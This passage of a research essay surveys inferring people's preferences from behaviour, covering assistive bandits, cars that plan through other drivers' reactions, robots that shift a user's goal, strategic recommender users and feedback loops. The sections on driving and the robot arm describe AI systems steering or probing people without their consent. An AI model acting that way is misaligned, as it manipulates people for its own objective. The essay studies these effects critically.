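The observer benefits from this only if it knows that the person is learning. In the same grid world, an observer that assumed the learner had stopped learning gave the true reward function barely more than its starting probability of 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. The early demonstrations misled it most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers collect data. Knowing roughly how the person learns was usually enough. For one type of learner, the observer gave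 the true reward function a probability of at least 20% across a wide range of wrong settings for the learning rule. All of these learners were simulated, and real people may not follow any of their learning rules.

*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards she doesn't know. The observer sees her choices but not her rewards. If she follows one of two standard learning methods and the observer knows which, the observer can estimate how much worse each option is than the best one. Roughly, the more times she tries an option before dropping it, the closer it probably is to the best one, so an option she drops after two tries is probably much worse than one she drops after fifty.

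An observer can rank the options by counting how often the person tries each one, but estimating their rewards requires knowing the details of how she chooses. Accuracy also depends on how much she explores. The smallest error that any estimation method can guarantee shrinks with the square root of the number of times she tries an option she likes less, so halving the error takes four times as many of those tries. A person whose rewards are easier to estimate therefore makes worse choices while she learns.

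Some people learn sensibly, yet their choices reveal almost nothing about their preferences except which option they like best. For example, a viewer might sample every kind of video at random for a month and then watch only her favourite. How often she watched the other kinds doesn't show how much she liked them, because she chose them at random.

### When help affects what a person discovers

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), the observer is a robot that acts as well as watches. In each round, the person asks for an option, and the robot picks either that option or another. She experiences the result, but the robot sees only what she asks for. The robot's picks therefore determine which options she tries and what she can learn about her own tastes. Her tastes stay fixed while she learns about them.

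A robot that gives a person whatever she asks for most often can help her if she already knows what she likes and only makes occasional mistakes. If she is still learning, it can keep her from finding something she would like more. Suppose she knows how much she enjoys news but is unsure about cooking, and the first cooking video she sees happens to be a bad one. She asks for news, the robot gives her news, and she never sees another cooking video. A person who always picks what has gone best so far can get stuck this way without a robot, but this robot does nothing to prevent it.

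A better robot still gives her each option from time to time, but less and less often. Chan and colleagues prove that if she most often asks for the option that has been best so far, she and this robot will eventually choose the best option nearly all the time. They also trained robots for a version of the game in which the robot either picks an option itself or lets the person choose. The robot that modelled her as still learning her tastes first tried the options so that she could get to know them, then watched what she chose, and finally picked her apparent favourite. A robot that assumed she already knew her tastes skipped the first stage.

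The experiments used simulated people who chose among four options for 50 rounds, with each choice paying 0 or 1. One simulated person usually picked the option that had done best so far and occasionally picked at random. A robot with the right model of her raised her total reward by 2.13, while one that assumed she already knew her tastes lowered it by 3.95. When the robot mistook learning for random error, four of the five types of learner did worse than with no help, though one of them only slightly. The fifth type was the only one based on a model of how people behave in bandit problems, so it is unclear how often the mistake would hurt real people.

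A robot with the wrong theory of how a person learns could also do harm. The simulated person in the last example benefited only when the robot's model of her was exactly right, a stricter requirement than Giles and Chan found for inference alone. One likely reason is that a robot's mistakes, unlike a passive observer's, affect what the person experiences next.

People who learn well by themselves are not always the easiest to help. For example, a person might stay with an option after a win and switch after a loss. This is a poor strategy because it abandons good options after one bad result, but the robot can infer from each choice exactly what the last reward was. With a suitable robot, this person's average shortfall from always choosing the best option was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. The person isn't trying to inform the robot, though people who know that a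 system is watching sometimes do.

### What watching a learner can prove

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can be sure of learning about a learner's preferences without knowing the learner's exact method. It considers two models of the learner.

A no-regret learner may make mistakes, but her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. Regret is the total reward she would have got by always taking the best action, minus what she actually got. If her regret is 10 after 100 choices and 100 after 10,000, the average has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01.

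The other learner estimates each action's reward and makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on her current estimates, which converge to the true values. Since β is fixed, she still sometimes chooses worse actions even after she knows her preferences perfectly.

| What the observer wants to find | No-regret learner | Learner who converges to Boltzmann-rational choice |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Proved possible | Conjectured |
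| How often a Boltzmann-rational person with her preferences would choose each action | Proved impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The reward of every action | Proved impossible in general | Proved possible, with conditions |

These results cover both a single repeated choice and a series of situations in which each action affects the next.

An observer can easily predict a no-regret learner's best action by assuming it is whatever she did last. The observer is wrong whenever she is, but the average loss from these mistakes shrinks over time. The observer can't recover her full reward function, however, because her choices may never reveal how much she values the other actions. A viewer who only ever clicks cooking videos has no regret whether she dislikes everything else or likes everything equally. This is consistent with the bandit result of Guo and colleagues, because their observer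 knows how the learner explores, whereas a no-regret learner may not explore at all.

The Boltzmann learner keeps trying every action, so the observer can count how often she takes each one and use logarithms to convert the frequencies into rewards, as in the ten-click example. Errors come from chance variation in her choices and from her own early mistakes, and both average out over time if she learns fast enough. The observer must know β and must fix the sum of the rewards in advance, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change her choices. The guarantee also holds only after she has tried every action at least once, and it is weak when she takes some action very rarely.

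Finding the best action is still a conjecture in this case, even though someone who knows every reward also knows which action has the highest, because the conjectures include specific limits on the total error. These limits would apply from the first choice and wouldn't get worse when some action is rare.

In all of these results the observer only watches, and the paper leaves the case where it acts through the learner to future work. A feed both tracks its viewer's behaviour and decides what she can try. If it stops showing news before she has watched any, she never reaches the point where the guarantee for her full reward function starts to apply.

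## Using inferred goals to steer people

A self-driving car's movements change what the drivers around it do. If it pulls in front of someone, she will probably brake. Traditional planning software predicts where other cars will go and keeps out of their way, which tends to make the car defensive and hard for other drivers to understand. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, proposed making use of these reactions. They used IRL to learn a driver's reward function, predicted from it how she would respond to each manoeuvre, and had the car choose the manoeuvre with the best predicted outcome for itself, given her response.

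### Planning through the other driver's response

Sadigh's dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), sets out the method. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of five features: her distance from the edges of the road, from the middle of the lane and from the other car, the difference between her speed and the limit, and whether she is pointing along the road. The weights come from the demonstrations of one person, who drove among autonomous cars that followed precomputed routes and so never reacted to her.

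The car's plan then comes from two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

driver's response to u_R = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

car's plan = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, driver's response to u_R)

Here x is the current situation, u_R and u_H are the car's and the driver's next few control inputs (steering and acceleration), R_H is the inferred reward function, and R_R is the one the builders gave the car. To score any plan for the car, the program must first compute the driver's best response to it.

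A simplified example, in which each car's only choice is its speed, shows how this produces steering. Suppose the car drives at *a* miles per hour in front of a woman who would like to do 30. Her reward for driving at speed *h* is −(*h* − 30)² − 3(*h* − *a*)², which penalises her for leaving her preferred speed and, more heavily, for not matching the car ahead. Her best speed is therefore (30 + 3*a*)/4. If the car does 30, so does she, and if it slows to 26, she slows to 27. A planner rewarded most when she does 27 will therefore choose 26. A planner that models her as an obstacle moving at a constant 30 would gain nothing by slowing down, because it would predict no change in her speed.

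In the example, the driver slows by 0.75 mph for every 1 mph the car slows. The real planner similarly calculates how much the driver's best reply would change if the car's plan changed slightly. It uses the result to improve the plan, which makes the search fast enough to run in close to real time.

In Sadigh's model, the driver responds to the car's plan as if it were fixed. A more complete model would treat the driver and the car as players in a game, each reasoning about what the other will do. Sadigh rejects this because such games are too slow to solve and because people don't solve games in everyday tasks. Her model also assumes that the driver can tell what the car is about to do, which is more plausible over a short horizon. The program plans only a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Sadigh acknowledges that this model of the driver would not work well in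 adversarial situations.

The optimisation produced several recognisable manoeuvres that nobody had programmed as signals. The car merged in front of a driver to slow her down, blocked two lanes to move her into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that she would go first. Sadigh and colleagues ran a user study, and the results suggested that the car could get real people to make the changes it had planned for.

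The study shows less about real roads. Participants controlled a car in a simulation seen from above, which Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) compare to a video game in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*. They faced no physical danger and felt none of the motion that drivers normally respond to. It is also unclear how much the inferred reward function contributed to the result. Most people brake when a car cuts in front of them, so a planner with quite inaccurate weights could still slow them down.

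These drivers' preferences stayed the same while their behaviour changed. The woman who slows to 27 still wants to do 30, but the next log will record her doing 27. A program that includes the car ahead in its model can infer that she prefers 30, while one that takes her preferred speed directly from the log will underestimate it.

### Provoking a reaction to learn from it

A driver stuck behind a slow car reveals little about how fast she would like to go. According to *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, a 2023 simulation study, an autonomous car that does nothing to trigger a reaction will infer that she wants to go only as fast as it does. The study's car therefore probes for her desired speed. If that speed is above a cutoff, set at 23 metres per second, the car heads for the widest gap in the inner lane and brakes in front of her, and she changes lanes.

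Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, also used probing to estimate a driver's style or level of attention. For example, the car inches forward at a junction to see whether the other driver will let it through. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues gives the reward for this behaviour:

reward = uncertainty about the driver now − uncertainty after the next step + λ × reward for the car's own goal

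The builders choose λ, which sets how much the car's own progress counts relative to learning about the driver. The car identified drivers' styles significantly more accurately by probing than by passive observation.

This resembles the random screens in the video feed, since in both cases the builders know what the system did to produce the behaviour it recorded. But a random screen gives the viewer a slightly worse selection of videos, while a probe on the road may make someone brake purely so that the car can measure how she brakes.

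### How well the model predicted real drivers

Siebinga and colleagues rebuilt the 2018 driver model and tested it on drone footage of traffic on German motorways. They tried to fit separate weights to each of 5,581 moves into a left-hand lane. The fitting failed for 2,302, apparently because the program kept moving towards weights that reward drivers for departing from their desired speed.

One possible reason is how the replica defined desired speed. Nobody had asked the drivers, so it used the highest speed each one reached in a recording that averaged about 14 seconds. A driver held up by traffic for most of that time would seem to enjoy driving slowly, and one held up for all of it would seem to want to go no faster, like the woman doing 27.

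Siebinga and colleagues put each of the 3,279 fitted models back into the situation it had learned from and gave it the exact future path of every neighbouring vehicle, which made this close to the easiest test possible. All of the real drivers had changed lanes safely, but the models did so in 40.2% of cases. They hit another vehicle in 26.7%, left the road in 15.0% and stayed in their lane in 18.1%. When the models did change lanes, their average gap to the vehicle ahead was 0.85 seconds, compared with 1.05 seconds for the real drivers.

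Many of the crashes had the same cause. The collision feature puts a zone of fixed size around every vehicle and penalises a driver for entering it. Real drivers often entered that zone while changing lanes, presumably because they could see that it was safe. The program could fit this behaviour only by giving collisions a low weight, as if the drivers cared little about them. With that low weight, the model had no incentive to change lanes, because entering the zone in the next lane still carried a penalty, so it stayed in its lane until it ran into the vehicle in front.

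This is the common problem of a missing feature, but here fitting the weights made it worse. Siebinga and colleagues point out that hand-picked weights would probably have produced lane changes at the wrong moment, whereas using IRL with a badly shaped feature produced a driver model that didn't penalise crashing. They suggest replacing distance with time to collision, which accounts for how fast two vehicles are approaching each other.

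The test was harsh in that the model looked only a fifth of a second ahead, which is too short to capture why a driver overtakes a lorry. It planned five steps ahead, as in the earlier work, but each step was a single frame of the recordings. Each model also learned from a single lane change. Siebinga and colleagues blame the features more than the amount of data, but they left longer horizons to future work and did not test how a car that relied on these predictions would behave.

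Other driver models based on IRL may be better. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that drivers compare whole candidate paths, such as staying in lane or moving over, and anticipate how the vehicles around them will react. On American motorway data, reward functions fitted to individual drivers predicted their paths significantly better than a single function shared by all drivers. This is evidence against applying one demonstrator's weights to all other drivers, as the original planner did. However, Huang and colleagues judged their models mainly by how close the predicted paths came to the real ones, and Siebinga and colleagues warn that a path can pass this test and still collide with a car in the next lane.

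When a planner uses a model of a driver to steer her, the size of the model's error matters less than whether it affects the response the plan relies on. A car that merges in front of a driver relies on her braking, which she will very likely do. Braking to make the driver behind change lanes is less certain to work, because she could also brake and stay behind, or fail to react in time. If she doesn't change lanes, the planner has slowed two cars for nothing and may have created a hazard.

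### Routes and step goals

Systems can also use people's inferred goals to make suggestions to them. Barnes and colleagues, for instance, used IRL to learn route preferences from trips in Google Maps. Navigation apps suggest routes as well as record them, so some of the trips they learn from may follow their own suggestions. How much this affects any real app has to be measured, but the possible error is easy to calculate.

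Suppose drivers have no preference between two routes and the app suggests the first. If 60% of them follow any suggestion and the rest split evenly, 80% take the first route. A program that doesn't account for the app's suggestion will infer a reward difference of 1.386 with β set to 1, the same as from eight cooking clicks in ten. If the app then recommends the route with the higher estimated reward, it will suggest the first route again and collect more trips that seem to confirm the estimate.

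The usual correction for exposure would not help, because both routes were on the map. The log would need to record which route the app suggested. Swapping the suggestion on a few trips would then show its effect. In this example, 80% of drivers on those trips would take the second route.

Fitness apps openly try to change people's behaviour by setting step goals. In the CalFit trial, Zhou and colleagues (2018) estimated parameters for each user from their step counts and used them to set that user's daily goals. With this method, a user's next step count is partly a response to a goal based on their earlier counts.

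Suppose a user walks 7,000 steps a day without a goal, and 7,500 when an app sets her a goal of 8,000. A program that left the goal out of its model would estimate her usual level as 7,500. One that included the goals could separate her usual level from her response to them, but only if the goals varied. In either case, step counts alone would not show whether she had come to enjoy walking or was only trying to meet the goal.

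### Robots that change what a person believes or wants

The driving planner models a person who reacts but never learns. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, describe a person by a set of numbers, θ, that changes with experience. θ can stand for what she believes about a robot arm, such as how heavily it responds to her commands, or for the goal she is pursuing, or for how she likes to do a task. Reddy and colleagues had inferred people's mistaken beliefs and held them fixed. Here the beliefs move:

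next θ = f(initial θ, everything she has seen so far, everything she has done so far)

At each moment she acts according to the usual Boltzmann formula, with the value of each action calculated from her current θ. Nobody can observe θ directly, so the method searches for the f that makes her recorded actions most likely. Tian and colleagues represent f with a neural network, so they don't have to assume a particular theory of how people learn. To make the search feasible, they approximate the physics and the person's rewards with formulas simple enough to solve exactly.

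The robot then plans with θ, the person's beliefs and goals, as part of the state of the world. Its actions affect what she sees, which affects θ and therefore what she does next. Mathematically, the robot can change θ much as it can change the position of a cup on a table.

In one simulated task, a person steers a robot arm towards one of three trays to put down an object. Only one tray has room, which the robot's sensors have detected but she hasn't noticed. The arm's movement is the average of her command and the robot's. The robot is rewarded for reaching the tray with room and penalised for overriding her, but its reward includes no term for changing her mind.

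A robot that planned with a model of how the user learned pushed hard at the start, until she switched to the right tray and needed less help. A robot that assumed her goal was fixed pushed less. She and this robot worked against each other for a while, and then the robot stopped resisting and carried out her commands. The first robot changed her goal because that was an easier way to finish the task. The same effect can appear in systems whose builders never considered influence.

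The result depends on how the simulated person learns. She watches how the arm moves and shifts towards whatever goal would make that movement likely. In effect, she runs IRL on a movement that is half the robot's. People may sometimes work out what they want this way, but the simulation assumes that they do. It shows that a planner will exploit this kind of learning where it exists, but not that pushing someone's hand towards a tray makes them want to use it.

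It is also debatable whether her preferences changed. Tian and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that her reward could have stayed the same while her subgoals changed. On that reading, she had always wanted an empty tray and learned which one was empty, and a log of her commands would look the same as if her preferences had changed.

In their experiments with real people, Tian and colleagues tested only the teaching of physical facts. Twelve participants first learned, without help, to steer a robot arm by pointing a finger at a webcam, and their data were used to model how people learn. Ten others then guided the arm around four points on a table and had to learn to compensate for software that made it drift in one direction. Each did the task with a robot that taught and with one that did not, with a different drift each time, in three attempts of about a minute.

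The teaching robot exaggerated the drift at first so that people would notice it sooner. Their commands were significantly closer to optimal than when they learned alone. Yet they did not report controlling or understanding the arm better, which Tian and colleagues attributed to the short sessions. The study had ten participants, all from technical backgrounds, so it suggests only that a robot can speed up this kind of learning, at least briefly, without people noticing the difference.

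The arm's paths in such a session need careful interpretation because half of every movement came from the robot, which also enlarged the drift seen in the early paths. The person's own commands are better evidence, but they change as she learns.

Tian and colleagues also worry that if a person has a bias their model leaves out, such as thinking only a moment ahead, the neural network will adjust its estimate of her beliefs to account for it. The robot would then try to correct beliefs she may not hold, and could influence her in ways nobody intended.

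### Who agreed to be steered

Someone who installs a fitness app to walk more has asked for help changing her behaviour. She can see the goal, ignore it, or delete the app. She has agreed to the system's basic purpose, though her agreement has limits.

The case of the person at the robot arm is less clear. She asked for help moving an object, and Tian and colleagues assume in their simulations that the robot knows which tray is best. She would probably be glad to learn that the other two trays are full. But the robot could tell her this and leave the decision to her, instead of pushing against her hand until she changed her mind.

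The other driver has not agreed to be influenced, and the nested optimisation uses her reward function only to predict what she will do. Unless the builders put her interests into R_R, the car's plan would be the same whether slowing down delayed her by a second she didn't care about or made her late for work. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) reports that game-theoretic planners like this one were starting to make cars more aggressive, and proposes that they also plan for courtesy. It also found that courtesy helps explain how people drive, which suggests that a model without it misses something drivers already do for each other.

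*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) uses the same kind of planning to arrange traffic more efficiently, which could also benefit the drivers being influenced. It acknowledges that optimising the car's reward can "implicitly manipulate" what those drivers do. Cars influence people even when their planning ignores this effect. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh criticises the industry's habit of treating people as moving obstacles and argues that safe interaction depends on the ways cars affect them.

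These are reasons to model the influence, though they don't settle which kinds are acceptable. People also edge into each other's lanes without asking, but the driver who gets cut off can usually guess what the other one wants. She can't tell when a car has slowed down in front of her to find out how she will react.

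## How people act when they know they are being modelled

A viewer who believes that her feed learns from her clicks has to consider both whether a video is worth watching and how clicking on it will affect what the feed shows her next. She may scroll past a bread video she would enjoy because she doesn't want a week of bread videos. Her preferences are the same, but her behaviour has changed before the feed has even acted on its estimate of them.

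This can reverse what an observer infers. Suppose watching the video is worth 1 point more to her than scrolling past it. With β set to 1, the Boltzmann formula predicts that she clicks 73% of the time. If she also expects a click to bring unwanted bread videos, worth −2 points in total to her, clicking is worth 1 point less than scrolling past and she clicks 27% of the time. An observer that treats the click as a choice between only watching and scrolling will infer that she dislikes the video as much as she likes it. Correcting for exposure would not help, because the feed showed her the video every time.

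### Teaching a robot on purpose

If the person and the system want the same thing, she can use her behaviour to help it learn. This is the situation in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the game from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which the person and the robot both receive her reward but only she knows what it is. They see each other's actions, and the reward is

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the person wants. The robot starts with a probability for each value θ might have. The rules don't tell her to teach or the robot to learn, but both have a reason to, since a robot that knows θ can earn more for both of them.

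In the paper's worked example, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and then the robot makes a larger batch by itself. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely. The person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each.

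Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. With no robot around, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects her to act this way will take two staples to mean that θ could be anything below 0.5, and it will make 90 staples. If she makes one of each, it will conclude that θ is exactly 0.5 and make 50 of both. Counting both her items and the robot's, the totals are:

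two staples: 1.02 + 90 × 0.51 = 46.92

one of each: 1 + 50 × 0.49 + 50 × 0.51 = 51

She gives up 0.02 points to get a batch worth 4.1 points more. By the same calculation, making one of each is better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). The robot's estimate of θ is slightly wrong for nearly everyone who makes one of each, but the robot still produces the batch they want.

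Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid. In their illustrated example, the highest-reward route went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that area's location. A teaching route visited both good areas. Across 500 random sets of reward weights, robots that used maximum-entropy IRL learned significantly better from teaching routes. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderate number of mistakes, because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a route, and one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between reward functions that share the same best route.

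An algorithm designed these teaching routes. A human teacher has to think about how the robot learns as well as the task, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that people may find it easier just to do the task well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still expect experienced users to teach. Users who do so will break standard IRL's assumption that they are simply trying to do the task well.

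### Mistaking teaching for ordinary choice

A robot learning from a person can mistake teaching for ordinary behaviour, or the reverse. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared these two mistakes. They call a person literal if she does what is best for the task and pedagogic if she acts to teach. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes she is teaching.

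Suppose a robot has to learn from one walk whether the grass is off limits. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show this. Starting from even odds, a robot that sees the person take the pavement and assumes they are literal puts the probability that the grass is off limits at two-thirds. A robot that assumes they are pedagogic puts it at 1, because a pedagogic person would have taken the grass if they could.

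If she was teaching, the literal robot favours the right conclusion, but with too little confidence. But if she was only walking, the pedagogic robot has treated a choice that may have meant nothing as conclusive evidence.

Milli and Dragan prove that taking ordinary behaviour for teaching is always at least as bad as the opposite mistake, in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff. They assume that teaching a literal robot works at least as well as not teaching it. And when the person isn't teaching, a literal robot does at least as well as a pedagogic one, because it has the right model of her. Putting these together gives

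teacher with literal robot ≥ non-teacher with literal robot ≥ non-teacher with pedagogic robot

They then tested both robots on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through small grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others also earned the points a learner scored after seeing their route. This second group was more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles. As the proof predicts, a pedagogic robot learned significantly less from people who weren't teaching than a literal robot learned from people who were. With the people who were teaching, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic one, but not significantly. These participants believed they were teaching another person, and they might have taught a robot differently.

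Variation among people partly explains the surprising result. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the teaching group. In simulations with that mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead after that fall, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways the study didn't identify.

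Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of behaviour did not improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan give a small example of a problem Steinhardt and Evans described, in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse at inferring goals. Suppose cooking fans and news fans each have one habit unique to their group and another that both groups share. A model can be wrong about how often news fans show their unique habit and still identify them correctly whenever they show it. Its accuracy at inferring goals depends on how well it infers which group a person showing the shared habit belongs to, and that habit may be a small part of the behaviour it predicts.

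### Users who train their feeds

A feed usually has a different objective from its viewer, so the two don't share the reward that cooperative IRL requires. The viewer may still try to teach the feed what she wants. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), Cen, Ilyas and Madry describe a user who skips unusual comedy videos that she enjoys because clicking them would worsen her later recommendations. In that example, both she and the platform do better than if she had clicked on everything she liked.

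*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) discusses how users and creators might try to influence recommendations, but predicts that most users will not behave strategically. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether users do, using a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. In two five-minute sessions, participants could like, dislike, skip and replay songs. The player chose every song at random, so participants' actions did not affect its choices. Participants were divided into groups that differed only in what the instructions led them to believe.

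Half of the participants expected personalised recommendations at the end, while the others thought the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, some read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others read that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The rest read nothing about how it learned.

People who thought the algorithm tracked their likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it was timing them. Expecting recommendations also led people to rate 3.6 more songs, skip 3 more within the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song. They seem to have used the session to train the algorithm instead of listening to the music they liked.

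Telling people that an algorithm uses likes comes close to asking them for likes, so some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues point out, however, that people who read about listening time gave fewer likes than people who read nothing, even though their instructions didn't mention likes. The comparison between people who did and didn't expect recommendations is more convincing, because those instructions didn't single out any behaviour. The effect on ratings was also larger among people who often used music recommendation services, who presumably had more to gain. But if people were adapting to get better songs, information about how the algorithm learned should have had the largest effect on those who expected recommendations, and the study found no strong evidence of this.

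In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described trying to influence the algorithms they use in everyday life. The figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, and its results varied considerably. One person clicked "like" on a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Others browse privately so that a single search won't affect their recommendations, or keep several YouTube accounts. One clicks "like" on things they dislike and "dislike" on things they like so that YouTube can't pigeonhole them.

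A like could therefore come from someone who enjoys the song, someone who wants other songs by the same band, or someone trying to confuse the system. No single correction works for all three. This ambiguity also makes it harder to test new algorithms. If likes go up after a change, the recommendations may have improved, or users may dislike them and be trying harder to fix them.

According to Cen and colleagues, the model in *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) shows that users may exaggerate how their tastes differ from other users', and that this affects minorities in particular. For example, someone who likes both chart pop and a little-known style of folk might stop clicking on pop for fear that a few clicks would lead the feed to treat her like the majority. She would get more folk but miss pop songs she would have enjoyed, and her log would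 make it look as if she doesn't care for pop.

On most real platforms, users have to guess how the algorithm learns, and someone who guesses wrong may get more of what she was trying to avoid. This is one argument for showing people what a system has inferred about them.

People also change their behaviour when they train an AI system to make decisions. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people responded to such offers, some believing that their answers would train an AI. According to WashU Arts & Sciences, at the researchers' university, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and those who thought they were training an AI were consistently more likely to insist on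 a fair share, even when it cost them money.

A system that treated the participants' answers as ordinary choices would overestimate how much they normally give up for fairness. But they kept behaving this way after learning that their answers no longer trained anything, so their ordinary choices had changed too. They may have formed a habit or come to care more about fairness, and their choices alone don't show which.

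### Training people to fit the algorithm

When an algorithm has the wrong model of how people answer questions, its designers can improve the model or change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests the second approach. Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid, where each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50.

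Most RLHF methods assume that people prefer the path with the higher "partial return", the sum of the rewards along it. People may instead judge by regret, which is how far the decisions on the path fell short of the best possible ones. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from the goal. One path takes three moves towards the goal and scores −3. The other takes three moves, picks up a coin and ends six moves from the goal, for a score of −2. The coin path has the higher partial return, but the first path has less regret, because the vehicle can still reach the best possible total of 45 after it, compared with at most 42 after the coin path. An algorithm that assumes one rule will give wrong estimates of the preferences of someone who uses the other.

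Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran five experiments, each with groups steered towards a particular rule and a control group.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Significant shift towards the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Both rules |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Both rules |
| Taught people in one game, then asked about another | 10 | Partial return only |
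| Reworded the question | 9 | Partial return only |
| Reworded the question in a game with random outcomes | 10 | Neither of the two rules tested |

The control question in the rewording experiments was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards partial return, but asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. The last experiment tested regret and a third rule, based on how much a path changes the total reward a person can expect. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was intended to encourage the third rule but produced a significant shift towards regret. All of the results except those in the first row are preliminary because there were only nine or ten people per group.

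In most of the experiments, the algorithm learned better reward functions from the influenced answers than from the control group's. In one exception, people who had learned to calculate partial return followed that rule more closely, but the reward functions learned from their answers performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to limits on how well the partial-return model can identify a reward function.

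They argue that their methods change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. The distinction is clear in these experiments because they had taught every participant the point values and could check what the algorithm learned against them. Someone comparing two plans from a chat assistant usually has no such values. If she is still making up her mind, a question about immediate outcomes might lead her to ignore consequences she would otherwise have considered.

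Some of this influence improves measurement. The question "Which path do you prefer?" is unclear about whether to judge the result or the driving, and answers from people who interpret it differently can't sensibly be combined. Telling people which one to judge fixes this. Training them to use partial return because it suits the algorithm is harder to defend, particularly since the regret model already fitted the control group's preferences fairly well in the two-game experiment. The training may move people away from a way of judging that they would endorse if asked.

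Every form influences the answers people give, so leaving them alone with a standard one doesn't avoid the problem. Even a predicted rating shown beside the scale may pull answers towards that prediction. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of collecting opinions on text summaries and image colours, with 360 participants. It recommends having people rank several options at once and show how far apart they consider them. This lets people express more than a choice between two options does, but it still doesn't show whether they held those opinions before they filled in the form.

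## How repeated inference and retraining shift behaviour

A feed can change what a viewer clicks by repeating a small error many times, even if nobody built it to influence her and she isn't trying to train it. Suppose she likes cooking videos slightly more than news, and clicks 1.1 cooking videos for every news video when the feed shows equal numbers of each. The feed starts with equal numbers, then shows each kind in proportion to her clicks in the previous round.

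### How a slight preference fills a feed

Her click odds in any round are the exposure odds multiplied by 1.1. Exposure is equal in the first round, so the odds of a cooking click are 1.1 to 1. The feed copies those odds into the second round, where her clicks come out at 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21 to 1. Every later round multiplies the odds by 1.1 again:

odds of a cooking click in round n = 1.1ⁿ

Cooking gets 52% of her clicks in round 1, 72% in round 10 and 95% in round 30. Her preferences haven't changed, and if round 31 showed a balanced screen, cooking would again get 52% of her clicks. But an observer who applied the ordinary Boltzmann formula to round 30 with β set to 1 would estimate the reward difference at 2.86, 30 times its real size of 0.095.

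The strength of her preference affects only how long this takes. At odds of 1.5 to 1, cooking passes 95% in round 8, and at 1.01 to 1, in round 296. The feed ends up almost entirely cooking either way, so its final state shows which kind she prefers but not by how much. Because the shift depends on the number of updates, a feed that retrained monthly would take 30 months to change as much as a daily one does in 30 days. A feed that showed only the kind of video she was more likely to click would change faster than either, because it would drop news after a single balanced round.

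The same rule can remove all news from her feed even if she has no preference. Suppose she clicks 20 videos a round at random, and 11 of them happen to be about cooking. The next round is then 55% cooking, and nothing in the rule moves the share back towards half. The shares keep changing at random until one kind gets no clicks, after which the feed never shows it again. On average this happens in under 30 rounds, and which kind remains is random.

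Correcting for exposure stops the drift. If the feed divides her click odds by the exposure odds, it gets 1.1 every time and keeps showing 52% cooking. Her clicks settle at about 55% cooking because both the screens and her tastes lean slightly towards cooking. The correction can't undo the feed's influence if the feed's predictions also change her tastes.

### When retraining settles

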